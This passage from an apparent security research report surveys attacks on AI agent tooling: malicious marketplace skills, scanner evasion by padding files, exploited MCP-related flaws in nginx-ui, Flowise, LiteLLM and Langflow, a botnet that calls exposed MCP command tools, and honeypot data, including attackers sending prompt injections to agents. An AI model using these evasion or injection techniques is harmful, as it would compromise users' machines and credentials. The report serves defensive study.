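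On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill, calling this "one layer". *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reports that VirusTotal also uses an AI model to read the whole skill and assess its behaviour, so it doesn't depend only on matching known malware. ClawHub later added its own review, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills it had marked as malicious.

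Unit 42 found five harmful skills available for download, including money-radar and letssendit. Two of the others, published on 17 May, offered help with the trading site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisite as the ClawHavoc campaign, but with a new server and a different stealer. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. The fifth skill contained a known ClawHavoc command followed by 22 MB of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

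Documentation for the TradingView skills sent readers to a text-sharing site for a command, a lure that more than 300 skills had used three months earlier. By then, a check for this lure should have caught the TradingView skills.

### Why the scanners disagree

On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills available on 31 May. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. A static scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge what a skill's instructions would let an agent do.

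| Result | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flagged it | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static scanner flagged it | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector flagged it | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| At least one flagged it | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three flagged it | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. This figure overstates the scanners' disagreement, because SkillSpector accounts for 91% of those single flags. It warns about what a skill could do, and many legitimate skills have broad capabilities. For example, SkillSpector gave a skill that syncs meeting notes its maximum risk score of 100, while ClawHub's review correctly classified it as clean.

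The comparison between VirusTotal and the static scanner is more informative because both look for signs of harmful code. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or 6.5%.

ClawScan combines the three results with information about the publisher, and an OpenAI model gives the verdict. ClawScan labelled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector 7%. About a quarter had no flag from any scanner. Humans did not check these labels for the study, so the labels can't be used to determine which scanner was right.

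Guo and colleagues compared twelve scanner configurations on samples they knew to be malicious. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills but only 21.6% of the full collection, most of which the researchers had generated to cover a wider range of attacks. It probably did well on the real skills because they came from published reports and relied on malware that antivirus companies already knew. It caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly.

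The most sensitive configuration, from Sentry, caught 98.4% of the full collection but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills. At the same rate, a marketplace of ClawHub's size would get about 15,800 false alarms:

67,453 × 937 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 15,800

ClawHub can't block that many legitimate skills, and its staff would struggle to read them all. It can reasonably use such a scanner to choose which skills to examine more closely, but not as the only basis for deciding what users may install.

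### Later campaigns

ClawHub still lets users publish skills. Its rules now ban disguised installation commands and bulk publishing of low-effort listings. These rules would have covered much of the ClawHavoc campaign. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns users that passing an audit does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials only later. A scan of the copies when they were first published would have found nothing wrong. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, according to the security company Zenity.

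On 26 November, the security company AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that had been running since July. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that it offered "improved" copies of popular skills for Claude Code and other coding agents. The copies worked like the originals but also started a renamed copy of the genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loaded a malicious file from the same folder, which installed a credential-stealing trojan. AIR found the malicious files in 487 GitHub repositories, 413 of them forks (users' copies of a project), so the total doesn't measure how many computers were infected.

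On 29 November, the directory skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills, which had passed three scanners. In June, researchers at Trail of Bits, another security company, had shown that they could get past the scanners the directory then used, usually in less than an hour. Zahn advises people to install skills only from the original author's repository and to look through the files first. Checking the files is necessary even with a trusted author, because the attackers had used a stolen GitHub token to put the malicious files into 20 real developers' repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

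## Flaws that attackers used against real systems

Besides writing malicious skills and packages, attackers have exploited flaws in legitimate software. The best-documented attacks on MCP features involve nginx-ui (a web server manager), Flowise (an agent builder), and LiteLLM (which connects applications to AI models). Attackers have used many more flaws in Langflow, another agent builder, but mostly in its ordinary web functions. All four products run as network services, and many owners leave them open to the internet.

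### nginx-ui: a login check at one address out of two

nginx is a widely used web server, and nginx-ui is a web interface for managing it. The developers of nginx-ui added MCP so that an AI assistant could change the server's configuration on request. Pluto Security, whose researcher Yotam Perkal found CVE-2026-33032, counted twelve MCP tools in nginx-ui, seven of which could change the configuration or restart the server.

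An MCP client connected to nginx-ui through two web addresses, receiving responses at `/mcp` and sending tool calls to `/mcp_message`. The developers required a login at `/mcp` but forgot to require one at `/mcp_message`, where the only protection was a list of permitted network addresses. That list was empty by default, and nginx-ui treated an empty list as permission for everyone. An attacker whose tool call was accepted could write a new configuration, which nginx-ui loaded immediately, and so redirect or copy the traffic of every website behind the server.

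Pluto Security reported the flaw on 4 March 2026. Version 2.3.4, released on 15 March, added the missing login check and an automated test to check that both addresses refuse callers who haven't logged in. Published records differ on which versions are safe, and the official CVE record lists versions up to 2.3.5 as vulnerable. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, advised users to install 2.3.6, the newest version at the time.

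Pluto Security's attack on nginx-ui starts with a credential, although the company writes that an attacker needs none. A tool call has to include a session number, which nginx-ui issues at `/mcp`, where the login check works. The researchers got one by supplying a secret value from the server's settings. An attacker could obtain that secret through another flaw, CVE-2026-27944, which let anyone download a full backup of nginx-ui along with the keys to decrypt it (The Hacker News, 2026).

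That backup flaw affects versions before 2.3.3, so an attacker could combine it with the MCP flaw to take over those versions without a password. Version 2.3.3 has only the MCP flaw, so an attacker would have to get the secret or a working session number another way. The severity score of 9.8 assumes an attacker with no account, so it fits the older versions better.

The evidence of attacks is thin. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* lists the flaw among 31 that attackers exploited that month. But the company's *April 2026 CVE Landscape* reports the activity on honeypots and dates it to 1 April, four days after the maintainers published their advisory. The April date is probably more reliable, because that report explains how the company saw the attack.

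VulnCheck added the flaw to its own list on 13 April. According to Rapid7, Recorded Future published its March findings the same day, so VulnCheck may have relied on them. Rapid7 cites only Recorded Future, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency writes in *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* that attackers are "reportedly" using the flaw. Kovacs, in *Exploited Vulnerability Exposes Nginx Servers to Hacking*, found no public information about the nature of the attacks. Because all these warnings may be based on one company's decoys, the case ranks at the second degree of evidence, attack attempts. Between 2,600 and about 3,000 copies of nginx-ui were visible on the internet that spring, but nobody knew how many were vulnerable.

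### Flowise: settings that run as code

Flowise lets people build an AI agent by connecting blocks on a screen. One block connects the agent to an MCP server, using settings that the user enters as text. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs*, Flowise ran this text as JavaScript (CVE-2025-59528). An attacker could therefore enter code instead of settings and run it with all of Flowise's access to the machine. Developers can avoid this kind of flaw by reading settings in a format that holds only data.

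Flowise's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6, released in September 2025. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the first attack about seven months later, in April 2026. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon says in Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* that all the activity up to then came from one address on the satellite internet service Starlink. This is again second-degree evidence, and one person may have been responsible for all the activity up to then. VulnCheck could see 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise online but not how many were still on a vulnerable version.

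The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0, although an attacker needs an API token, according to Flowise's advisory. The token requirement may be a small obstacle, because Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists Flowise among the AI tools that come with authentication switched off. Attackers had also used an earlier flaw in Flowise's custom MCP feature, CVE-2025-8943, to run operating system commands.

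### LiteLLM: a connection test that runs commands

Companies use LiteLLM as a gateway between their applications and the AI models they pay for. The gateway holds the keys to each model provider's service, so an attacker who takes it over can get every key.

LiteLLM let users test an MCP server before saving its settings. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the test accepted a complete configuration, including the command for a stdio server, and ran that command on the gateway (CVE-2026-42271, severity 8.7). Anyone with an API key for the gateway, even a low-privilege one, could therefore run programs there. OX Security had reported a similar LiteLLM flaw in April.

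Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that version 1.83.7 fixes the flaw by allowing only administrators to run the test. The gateway still runs the command, because testing a stdio server requires it. Anthropic had fixed MCP Inspector in much the same way.

Another flaw (CVE-2026-48710) could let an attacker get past LiteLLM's login without a key. Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM is built on, did not properly check the part of a web request that names the site. According to CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*, the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed on 1 June 2026 that the two flaws together allowed remote code execution without credentials. Users therefore had to update Starlette to 1.0.1 as well as LiteLLM.

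CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its known exploited vulnerabilities list on 8 June and gave federal agencies until 22 June to fix it. CybelAngel dates the patch to 8 May and counts 50 days from disclosure to exploitation, but it counts to the date of CISA's listing, and the attacks must have begun before then. Help Net Security noted at the time that nobody had published details of the attacks or confirmed that attackers were also using the Starlette flaw.

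In August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. Its account is the best evidence of a successful attack in any of these cases. The intruder ran code from the gateway's process and copied the keys and passwords in its memory. The intruder then used one of these to open the gateway's database and copy the provider keys and the keys LiteLLM had issued to its users. The intruder also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed rival miners' scheduled jobs and added an SSH key for getting back in. Updating LiteLLM afterwards would not have removed the SSH key or invalidated the stolen keys.

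This is third-degree evidence, a successful compromise. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder entered through the exposed gateway. It describes the break-in as "consistent with" the two-flaw attack, so the link to CVE-2026-42271 is only probable. The case does not reach the fourth degree because Microsoft names no victim and reports no loss beyond the stolen credentials and computing time.

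Wiz also found and reported a flaw in LiteLLM's MCP gateway, CVE-2026-59822. When a login token failed its check, the gateway created a user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request, so any token worked, even a single letter. Wiz later saw attackers try one-letter tokens on its decoys, which is indirect evidence that they used the flaw against real systems.

The reported link between LiteLLM and Qilin, a ransomware group, is much weaker. Wiz attributes it to unnamed "external researchers". CybelAngel writes that CISA's listing links the flaw to Qilin, but CISA's list records only whether ransomware groups have used a flaw and has no field for a group's name. CybelAngel adds that an AI gateway would suit Qilin's methods, which is plausible but is not evidence that Qilin attacked one. Neither company describes an incident. The intruder in Microsoft's case mined cryptocurrency,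 and no ransom demand was reported.

### NadMesh: taking over tools that work as designed

NadMesh is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one operator controls. The Chinese research lab QiAnXin XLab saw it spreading in early July 2026 and named it. According to the lab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, the operator uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find AI services such as Langflow and Ollama, and scans them before most other targets. Each hijacked machine then looks for more targets. The botnet collects cloud keys and records which AI models and MCP tools each machine could reach.

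NadMesh can take over an MCP server without using any flaw. All MCP servers answer the same request for a list of their tools, so an attacker doesn't need a separate method for each product. The bot asks for the list, picks a tool whose name suggests it runs commands, and calls it. If the owner has put such a tool online with no login, the server runs the attacker's command.

Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) reports a test of this behaviour in a sealed lab. The researchers gave the bot a fake MCP server with one tool, `execute_command`. The bot found the tool, called it with a harmless command that shows the current user's identity, and sent the server's reply to a stand-in for its controller. The fake server accepted every connection and never ran the command, so the test shows how the bot works but not how many servers it has captured.

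An older build of the bot also contained code for attacking nginx-ui, though Datadog never saw that code run. The code used the backup flaw as well as the MCP flaw, which supports the view that an attacker normally needs both.

XLab was tracking a growing number of infections, though it considered this still an early stage, so the botnet as a whole has reached the third degree of evidence. Firm evidence for the MCP route reaches only the second degree, because the operator's software has a category for successful attacks through an MCP database tool, but this doesn't show that any have succeeded.

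Forkast points out that most of NadMesh's other routes also go through services left open or protected by weak passwords. Owners have to require a login or take the service off the internet, because installing an update won't fix the problem. The MCP specification makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the standard and still be open to this attack.

### Langflow: many exploited flaws and a recent test

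Langflow, which IBM owns, has the longest record of attacks. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers had used by August 2026. VulnCheck had recorded attacks on only one of them before 2026. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python code.

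Six of the twelve were also on CISA's list:

| CVE | Root cause | Added by VulnCheck | Added by CISA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | No login check on a function that runs code | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Fails to check which website sent a request | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Loads code from an untrusted source | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
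| CVE-2026-33017 | Runs input as code | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Lets a caller choose another user's records | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Runs input as code | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

An administrator who followed only CISA's list would have learned of two of these flaws about four and five months late and missed the other six. One of those six, CVE-2026-33497, lets anyone read the key that signs Langflow's login tokens and use it to forge a login. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attempts to exploit it from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August. Users who install the fix also have to replace the key, in case someone has already copied it.

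Sources differ on how quickly the maintainers responded to CVE-2026-5027, a flaw that lets an attacker write files anywhere on the machine. Tenable reported it in January. The Stack reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge it and fix it in version 1.9.0, but CrowdSec dates that version to 14 April, which would make the delay closer to three months. Reiter and colleagues saw an attacker use the flaw on one of their decoys from 20 May. If CrowdSec's date is right, the fix had been available for about five weeks by then.

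Most of the Langflow evidence comes from decoys, so it is second-degree. The Stack reports that attackers used CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291 to breach copies of Langflow. That would be third-degree evidence if those copies were not also decoys. VulnCheck still saw hundreds of vulnerable copies online.

IBM announced two critical flaws in Langflow on 28 October 2026. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that both have a score of 9.8 and affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and that IBM fixed them in version 1.13.0 but offered no workaround. Ten days before the announcement, *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that attackers were already trying to exploit an earlier flaw in the product. Four days before the announcement, *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) described six new Langflow attacks in Metasploit, a free toolkit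 that both security testers and criminals use.

By early December, 38 days after the announcement, apparently no one had publicly reported an attack on either of the two critical flaws. That is too short a time to be reassuring, because while VulnCheck listed CVE-2025-3248 five days after its CVE record appeared, the first recorded attack on the Flowise flaw came seven months after the patch.

Attackers may also have little need for new flaws while old ones still work. Posts from November 2026, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), described an attacker using that flaw on a VulnCheck decoy to look for AI providers' keys. The flaw had been disclosed 19 months earlier. Microsoft had linked the attacker's address to a campaign run by AI agents.

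### What the exploited flaws have in common

A few of the exploited flaws can be compared with flaws for which the only evidence is a proof of concept:

| Flaw | Degree of evidence | Where the attack comes from | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | 2 | Internet | Nothing |
| nginx-ui, CVE-2026-33032 | 2 | Internet | A secret, available through another flaw in older versions |
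| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 2 | Internet | An API token, if the owner requires one |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | 3 | Internet | An API key, or the Starlette flaw |
| mcp-atlassian, CVE-2026-27825 and CVE-2026-27826 | 1 | Local network | Nothing |
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | 1 | Usually a web page | A developer who opens the page while Inspector is running |
| mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514 | 1 | A hostile server | A user who connects to it |
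| Anthropic's git server, three flaws | 1 | Text the agent reads | A model that obeys the text, and a tool that writes files |

An attacker can use any of the four exploited flaws by sending requests directly to a server. No user has to open a page, approve a dialog or ask an agent a question, and the attack doesn't depend on how a model responds. A script can send the same requests to thousands of addresses and get the same result on every vulnerable copy. To use the git server's flaws, an attacker would have to get text in front of an agent on each machine, and the model would have to follow it through six tool calls.

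Severity scores don't separate the flaws that attackers used from those with no reported attacks. Attackers used the LiteLLM flaw, which has a score of 8.7. The flaws in mcp-remote and the community AWS server have higher scores, 9.6 and 9.8, but no reported attacks.

A login requirement does not clearly separate the exploited flaws from the others. Three of the four exploited flaws nominally required a secret, a token or a key, but an attacker could often get around that requirement. OX Security also found products, such as Agent Zero and Langchain-Chatchat, that would run a command from a web page without any login, yet there are no reported attacks on those flaws. Popularity probably explains part of the difference, since an attacker with a script for Langflow or LiteLLM will find more machines, and more valuable keys, than one with a script for a little-known product.

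The pattern also reflects where security companies look. Recorded Future, VulnCheck and Wiz detect attacks with decoy servers on the internet. Those servers can't record a malicious web page reaching MCP Inspector on a developer's laptop. A lack of reported attacks on desktop tools is therefore weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for a server that several companies are watching.

These attacks did not involve a model, but that may matter less than internet exposure. Wiz's decoys also recorded attackers sending prompt injections to agents built with Flowise and similar tools, so criminals do try to manipulate models they can reach directly. Publishing a malicious package or skill and waiting for someone to install it is an easier way into a developer's laptop than exploiting a flaw.

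Owners of the three exploited MCP products who installed updates within two weeks of release would have been patched before every attack that has a public date. The nginx-ui patch came out 17 days before the first dated attack, the Flowise patch about seven months before, and the LiteLLM patch a month before CISA's listing. Some attacks before those dates may have gone undetected.

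## What decoy servers recorded

Most of the evidence that attackers targeted nginx-ui, Flowise and Langflow came from honeypots, or decoy systems. Researchers have also built decoys that imitate MCP servers. In autumn 2025, these decoys recorded no attacks aimed at MCP. By July 2026, visitors to a different decoy were running commands and stealing keys.

### How an MCP decoy works

An MCP decoy listens at a public web address and answers the protocol's messages as a real server would. It offers tools an attacker would want, such as ones that run commands or look up stored passwords. The tools return invented data, and the decoy logs each request with its time and source address. The operator keeps the decoy separate from real systems so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach them.

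The operator can also plant canary credentials, which are access keys that look genuine but that no legitimate user has a reason to try. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) describes decoys with such keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) in their files. When a thief uses one at AWS, the researchers get an alert.

A visitor can go through several steps, and the later ones are much better evidence of an attack:

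| What the visitor does | What it shows | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Connects to a port | Someone has found the machine | Anyone scanning for any kind of service |
| Sends an MCP handshake | The visitor is looking for MCP servers | Companies and academics that count them |
| Asks for the list of tools | The visitor wants to know what the server can do | The same researchers |
| Calls a tool | The visitor is trying to use the server | Researchers testing for flaws |
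| Uses a planted key elsewhere | The visitor has stolen the key and is using it | Almost nobody |

The handshake is the message that identifies the client and the protocol version it supports. A program that only looks for web pages wouldn't send one, but a legitimate scanner might. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, describes how its scans identify MCP servers in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. If Padilla's program for testing public servers had reached a decoy, its requests would have looked like attacks.

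### Autumn 2025: found, then ignored

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, built three MCP decoys. One had no login, one required an API key, and one imitated a developer's machine with a key left exposed, to see whether anyone would use it.

Visitors found all three decoys within days. After that, the decoys received the same web probes and brief connections as any other machine on the internet, and nobody sent an attack specific to MCP. GreyNoise concluded that attackers had noticed MCP servers but were not pursuing them yet, but its wider sensor network recorded a growing number of scans for them.

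The commentary *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) described it as strange that the decoys had not picked up security vendors' internet-wide scans. It also noted that GreyNoise had not tried publishing a decoy server's code on GitHub. Doing so would have been useful, since several later attackers reached their victims through GitHub.

### January 2026: one busy address and a resale business

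On 4 January 2026, one IP address sent GreyNoise's sensors 1,245 sessions aimed at the setting where Flowise stores an MCP server's configuration. GreyNoise Labs (2026) identifies the target as the older Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-8943. The command in the sample it published only contacted an outside address, which would show the sender that the machine had run the command. Both criminals and security testers use this method to find vulnerable machines.

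GreyNoise Labs, which labels its report as AI-generated, infers that the operator understood how developers build MCP software. The same address sent 16,814 sessions that week, so the MCP setting was a small part of its activity:

1,245 ÷ 16,814 ≈ 7.4%

The sender therefore looks more like someone running a general scanner that included a test for this flaw. The requests also went to Flowise's ordinary web interface, so they are not evidence of direct attacks on MCP servers.

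Pillar Security ran a decoy that imitated several kinds of exposed AI service. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that it recorded 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They traced some of the sessions to a business that looked for AI models running without a login and resold access to them at discounts of 40% to 60%. The business typically checked the decoy two to eight hours after someone else had scanned it.

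A separate campaign searched for MCP servers and made up 60% of the attack traffic by late January. Cohen and Fogel believe its operator was preparing to move from MCP servers into companies' internal networks. A list of MCP servers could plausibly be used that way, but the decoy recorded reconnaissance, which doesn't show what the operator planned to do next.

The 60% share is also weak evidence of a general rise. A share can grow because other traffic falls, and Cohen and Fogel give no daily counts for the MCP campaign. They advise defenders to stop the campaign by blocking one network provider's addresses, so a single operator may have run most of it. The results come from one decoy over 40 days, according to their longer account.

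### May to July 2026: tool calls and stolen keys

The clearest evidence of attacks on MCP servers comes from a decoy that ran without a login from May to July 2026. OffSeq, a threat intelligence site, summarises the results without naming the researchers. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them spoke MCP, and 24 went on to exploit it:

24 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4% of all sources

24 ÷ 596 ≈ 4.0% of the sources that spoke MCP

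Most visitors that recognised the server therefore did not attack it. Some were probably researchers, and others may have been criminals making lists of targets. A source here is a network address, and one attacker can use several.

The 24 attackers ran 628 commands, read 255 files and made 248 lookups in the decoy's store of secrets, an average of 47 actions each. Nineteen were looking for credentials. Four tried to break out of the container, the sealed environment in which the server appeared to run. Some also tried to create accounts that would let them back in later.

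Someone then used three of the stolen keys on a live AWS account. In two cases they used Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, at the account owner's expense. The resale business that Cohen and Fogel described depends on this kind of access, although OffSeq reports no connection.

Someone who only wanted to count MCP servers would have no reason to use a stolen key, so these three cases are strong evidence of criminal intent. The researchers had planted the keys, and the account presumably belonged to them. If so, the thefts succeeded without harming a real victim, and the evidence remains at the second degree, attack attempts.

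### What intruders did with AI software

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow and other AI software for 90 days. The results show how well some intruders understood the software, but they can't establish a trend because Wiz published no count of attackers.

One group attacked LiteLLM through its test for new MCP servers. The group's program installed a cryptocurrency miner and then answered LiteLLM with a valid MCP handshake, so an administrator would have seen what looked like a working server. The program sent back the results of its commands as the description of a fake tool.

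Other intruders copied LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored in a file. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder named `.claude`, which an administrator would probably mistake for part of Claude Code.

Wiz also saw attackers test whether an agent would obey them. They told the agent to run a command that looked up a web address they controlled. If the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had run the command, even though they couldn't see its reply. Some then installed a miner. Wiz did not capture the wording of the instructions, so the example it prints is a reconstruction.

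### Scans of an ordinary website

A decoy may attract people who would ignore a normal server. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) avoided this problem by examining 14 days of logs from a small web host with no AI software, which ran a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic sites.

The logs contained about 200 requests related to AI agents and models, including valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses, more than for any other type of scan in the logs. Scanners also requested files such as `.cursor/mcp.json` and `.claude/.credentials.json`, which developers sometimes upload to a website by mistake. For the credential files, they checked only whether the files existed, which saves time when scanning many sites.

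Santander Pelaez concludes that this was a broad, distributed scan and not the work of one researcher. The 49 addresses don't prove that, because one operator could have rented them all. But someone counting MCP servers would have little reason to request credential files, and those requests show that by July 2026 scanners were looking for agents' passwords on ordinary websites. The host had no MCP server to answer the handshakes, so the number of addresses that would have called a tool can't be determined from the logs.

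### Attackers using other people's agents

Some attackers wanted to use the AI itself. In October 2026, Sekoia described an intruder who stole the credentials from a decoy Flowise server and then had the server's agent analyse reconnaissance data from real targets. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that an attacker used an exposed AI service to run an autonomous hacking agent against a French online shop. The owner of a service used this way pays for the model and may appear to be the source of the attack.

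Zenity's decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts, but a few addresses can make many attempts. Over six weeks, eight addresses sent nearly 600 requests targeting one LiteLLM flaw. The first request arrived within five days of the flaw's disclosure.

The most recent results come from 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama, which are programs for serving AI models. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, counted 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over the four weeks starting in late October. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything.

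Lenhard's text describes 2,161 requests as probes for MCP servers, while his table gives 2,161 as the number of addresses that sent them. The table is probably right, because it also puts these probes at 1.4% of all requests, which is about 6,000. The same activity looks much larger when counted by address:

2,161 ÷ 11,312 ≈ 19% of addresses

### Whether the rise is real

The studies seem to show attackers moving from no interest in MCP to regular attacks in less than a year, but each used a different decoy:

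| Study | Period | What the decoys imitated | Most serious activity related to MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Autumn 2025 | Three MCP servers | Discovery only |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Several exposed AI services | Reconnaissance |
| GreyNoise Labs | January 2026 | Many kinds of internet service | Commands sent to Flowise's MCP setting |
| OffSeq's summary | May to July 2026 | An MCP server with no login | Tool calls and use of stolen keys |
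| Wiz | 90 days in 2026 | LiteLLM, Flowise and others | Commands run through LiteLLM's MCP test |
| Lenhard | October to November 2026 | Servers for AI models | Probes for MCP servers |

Cohen and Fogel's 60% is a share of attack traffic at one decoy in late January, while Lenhard's 1.4% is a share of all requests to decoys that did not present themselves as MCP servers. The percentages can't be compared, so the lower figure is not evidence that interest in MCP collapsed between January and November.

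GreyNoise's result in 2025 could also have been partly luck. Suppose that attackers were already as common then as at the 2026 decoy, where 2.4% of sources attacked. The chance of seeing no attack would have depended on the number of visitors:

50 visitors: 0.976^50 ≈ 30%

200 visitors: 0.976^200 ≈ 0.8%

GreyNoise's summary gives no visitor count. With 50 visitors, the lack of attacks would be very weak evidence that attackers were rarer in 2025, but with 200 it would be good evidence. This assumes visitors acted independently, which they may not have. The 2026 decoy's tools may also have been more tempting, since they let visitors run commands and search for secrets.

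The best evidence of growth comes from the 2026 decoy, where tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. If 877 is the count for the first half of July, the decoy received about 58 calls a day. That is about 46 times the daily rate in May if the decoy was online all month, or about ten times if it was online only for the last week.

Some increase is normal for a new decoy, because attackers often choose targets from search engines such as Shodan, which take time to find new machines. A few busy attackers could also account for most of the increase. At the average of 47 actions per attacker, 877 calls would come from about 19 attackers, but a single automated program could make hundreds. The NadMesh botnet was spreading by early July and may have contributed, though nobody has reported a link.

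Even so, the change from 2025 to 2026 is probably real. The 2026 decoy and Wiz's decoys recorded attackers using MCP features in different products, and the makers of NadMesh built an MCP attack into their software. GreyNoise had already seen scanning increase on its own sensors. But the evidence isn't enough to estimate a growth rate. To measure one, researchers would have to run the same decoy unchanged for a year, count attackers as well as requests, and run an ordinary web server beside it for comparison.

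### Attacks that decoys miss

Public decoys can't record attacks on tools that run only on a developer's laptop, or cases where an agent obeys instructions in a support ticket. They also miss attacks through packages, such as the fake trading servers that The Hacker News described, because victims download the malware themselves, so attackers don't need to look for an exposed server.

Decoys are also poor at recording attacks on one particular company. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attacker who found a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host. The attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the server and compromised 56 customer projects. A general-purpose decoy wouldn't have had Mittwald's flaw or its customers' tokens. The breach is stronger evidence of harm than anything the decoys recorded, because the attack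 succeeded against real customers.

Attackers who do reach a developer's machine look for agents' files there too. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* describes attacks in November 2026 on Vite, a tool developers use to preview websites. The attackers' code searched for AWS keys and `.claude.json`, a Claude Code settings file. HoneyLabs' sensors recorded these attacks only because some developers leave Vite open to the internet.

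Companies can put decoys inside their own projects to cover some of this gap. Thinkst's *one for all the models out there* (2026) offers a fake MCP server that a company adds to a project's configuration file. A company that doesn't use MCP can set it to alert on any connection, which would mean an agent had opened the project. A company that does use MCP can leave the entry disabled and set the alert for tool calls to the decoy, which its own agents should never make. Such a decoy could reveal an intruder who has copied the project or taken over an agent, but it would not detect malware that only reads files.

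## Counting the flaws: vulnerability databases and large-scale scans

Decoy servers record what attackers try, but not how many real servers are vulnerable. To estimate that, researchers have counted CVE records, scanned the source code of thousands of MCP servers and probed servers on the public internet. Estimates of the share of servers with a flaw range from a few per cent to 43%, largely because the studies counted different things.

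### From 119 CVE records to 24 flaws

He et al. searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. Most were unrelated to AI, because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare.

| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | | 119 |
| Duplicates and reserved or rejected numbers | 11 | 108 |
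| Records about some other "MCP" | 72 | 36 |
| Passing mentions with no specific MCP component | 8 | 28 |
| Incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

Of the 24 flaws, 14 were rated Critical and seven High, together 87.5% of the total. Command injection (7), path traversal (5) and remote code execution (4) made up 66.7%. He et al. traced 18 of the flaws to poor input validation.

They placed 11 flaws in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs, but they used these labels loosely. The "servers" include the agent builder Flowise and MCPJam's testing console. The five "SDK" flaws include two in the official TypeScript SDK and one in a product from the company Arcade, so they are not all in official SDKs.

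The 87.5% figure also probably overstates the share of all MCP flaws that are serious, because researchers have more reason to request a CVE for a serious flaw than for a minor one. With only 24 records, changing one rating moves the share by about four percentage points. INCIBE rates one of the git server flaws as medium, and using its rating would lower the share to 83.3%.

### Wrong dates and missing records

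The dataset's January 2025 peak, with 14 of the 24 flaws, is an artefact of incomplete dates. Twenty of the records gave only a year, which the researchers' software turned into 1 January. Anthropic assigned CVEs to its three git server flaws in December 2025, but the dataset has only two records for that month, so at least one of the three has the wrong date.

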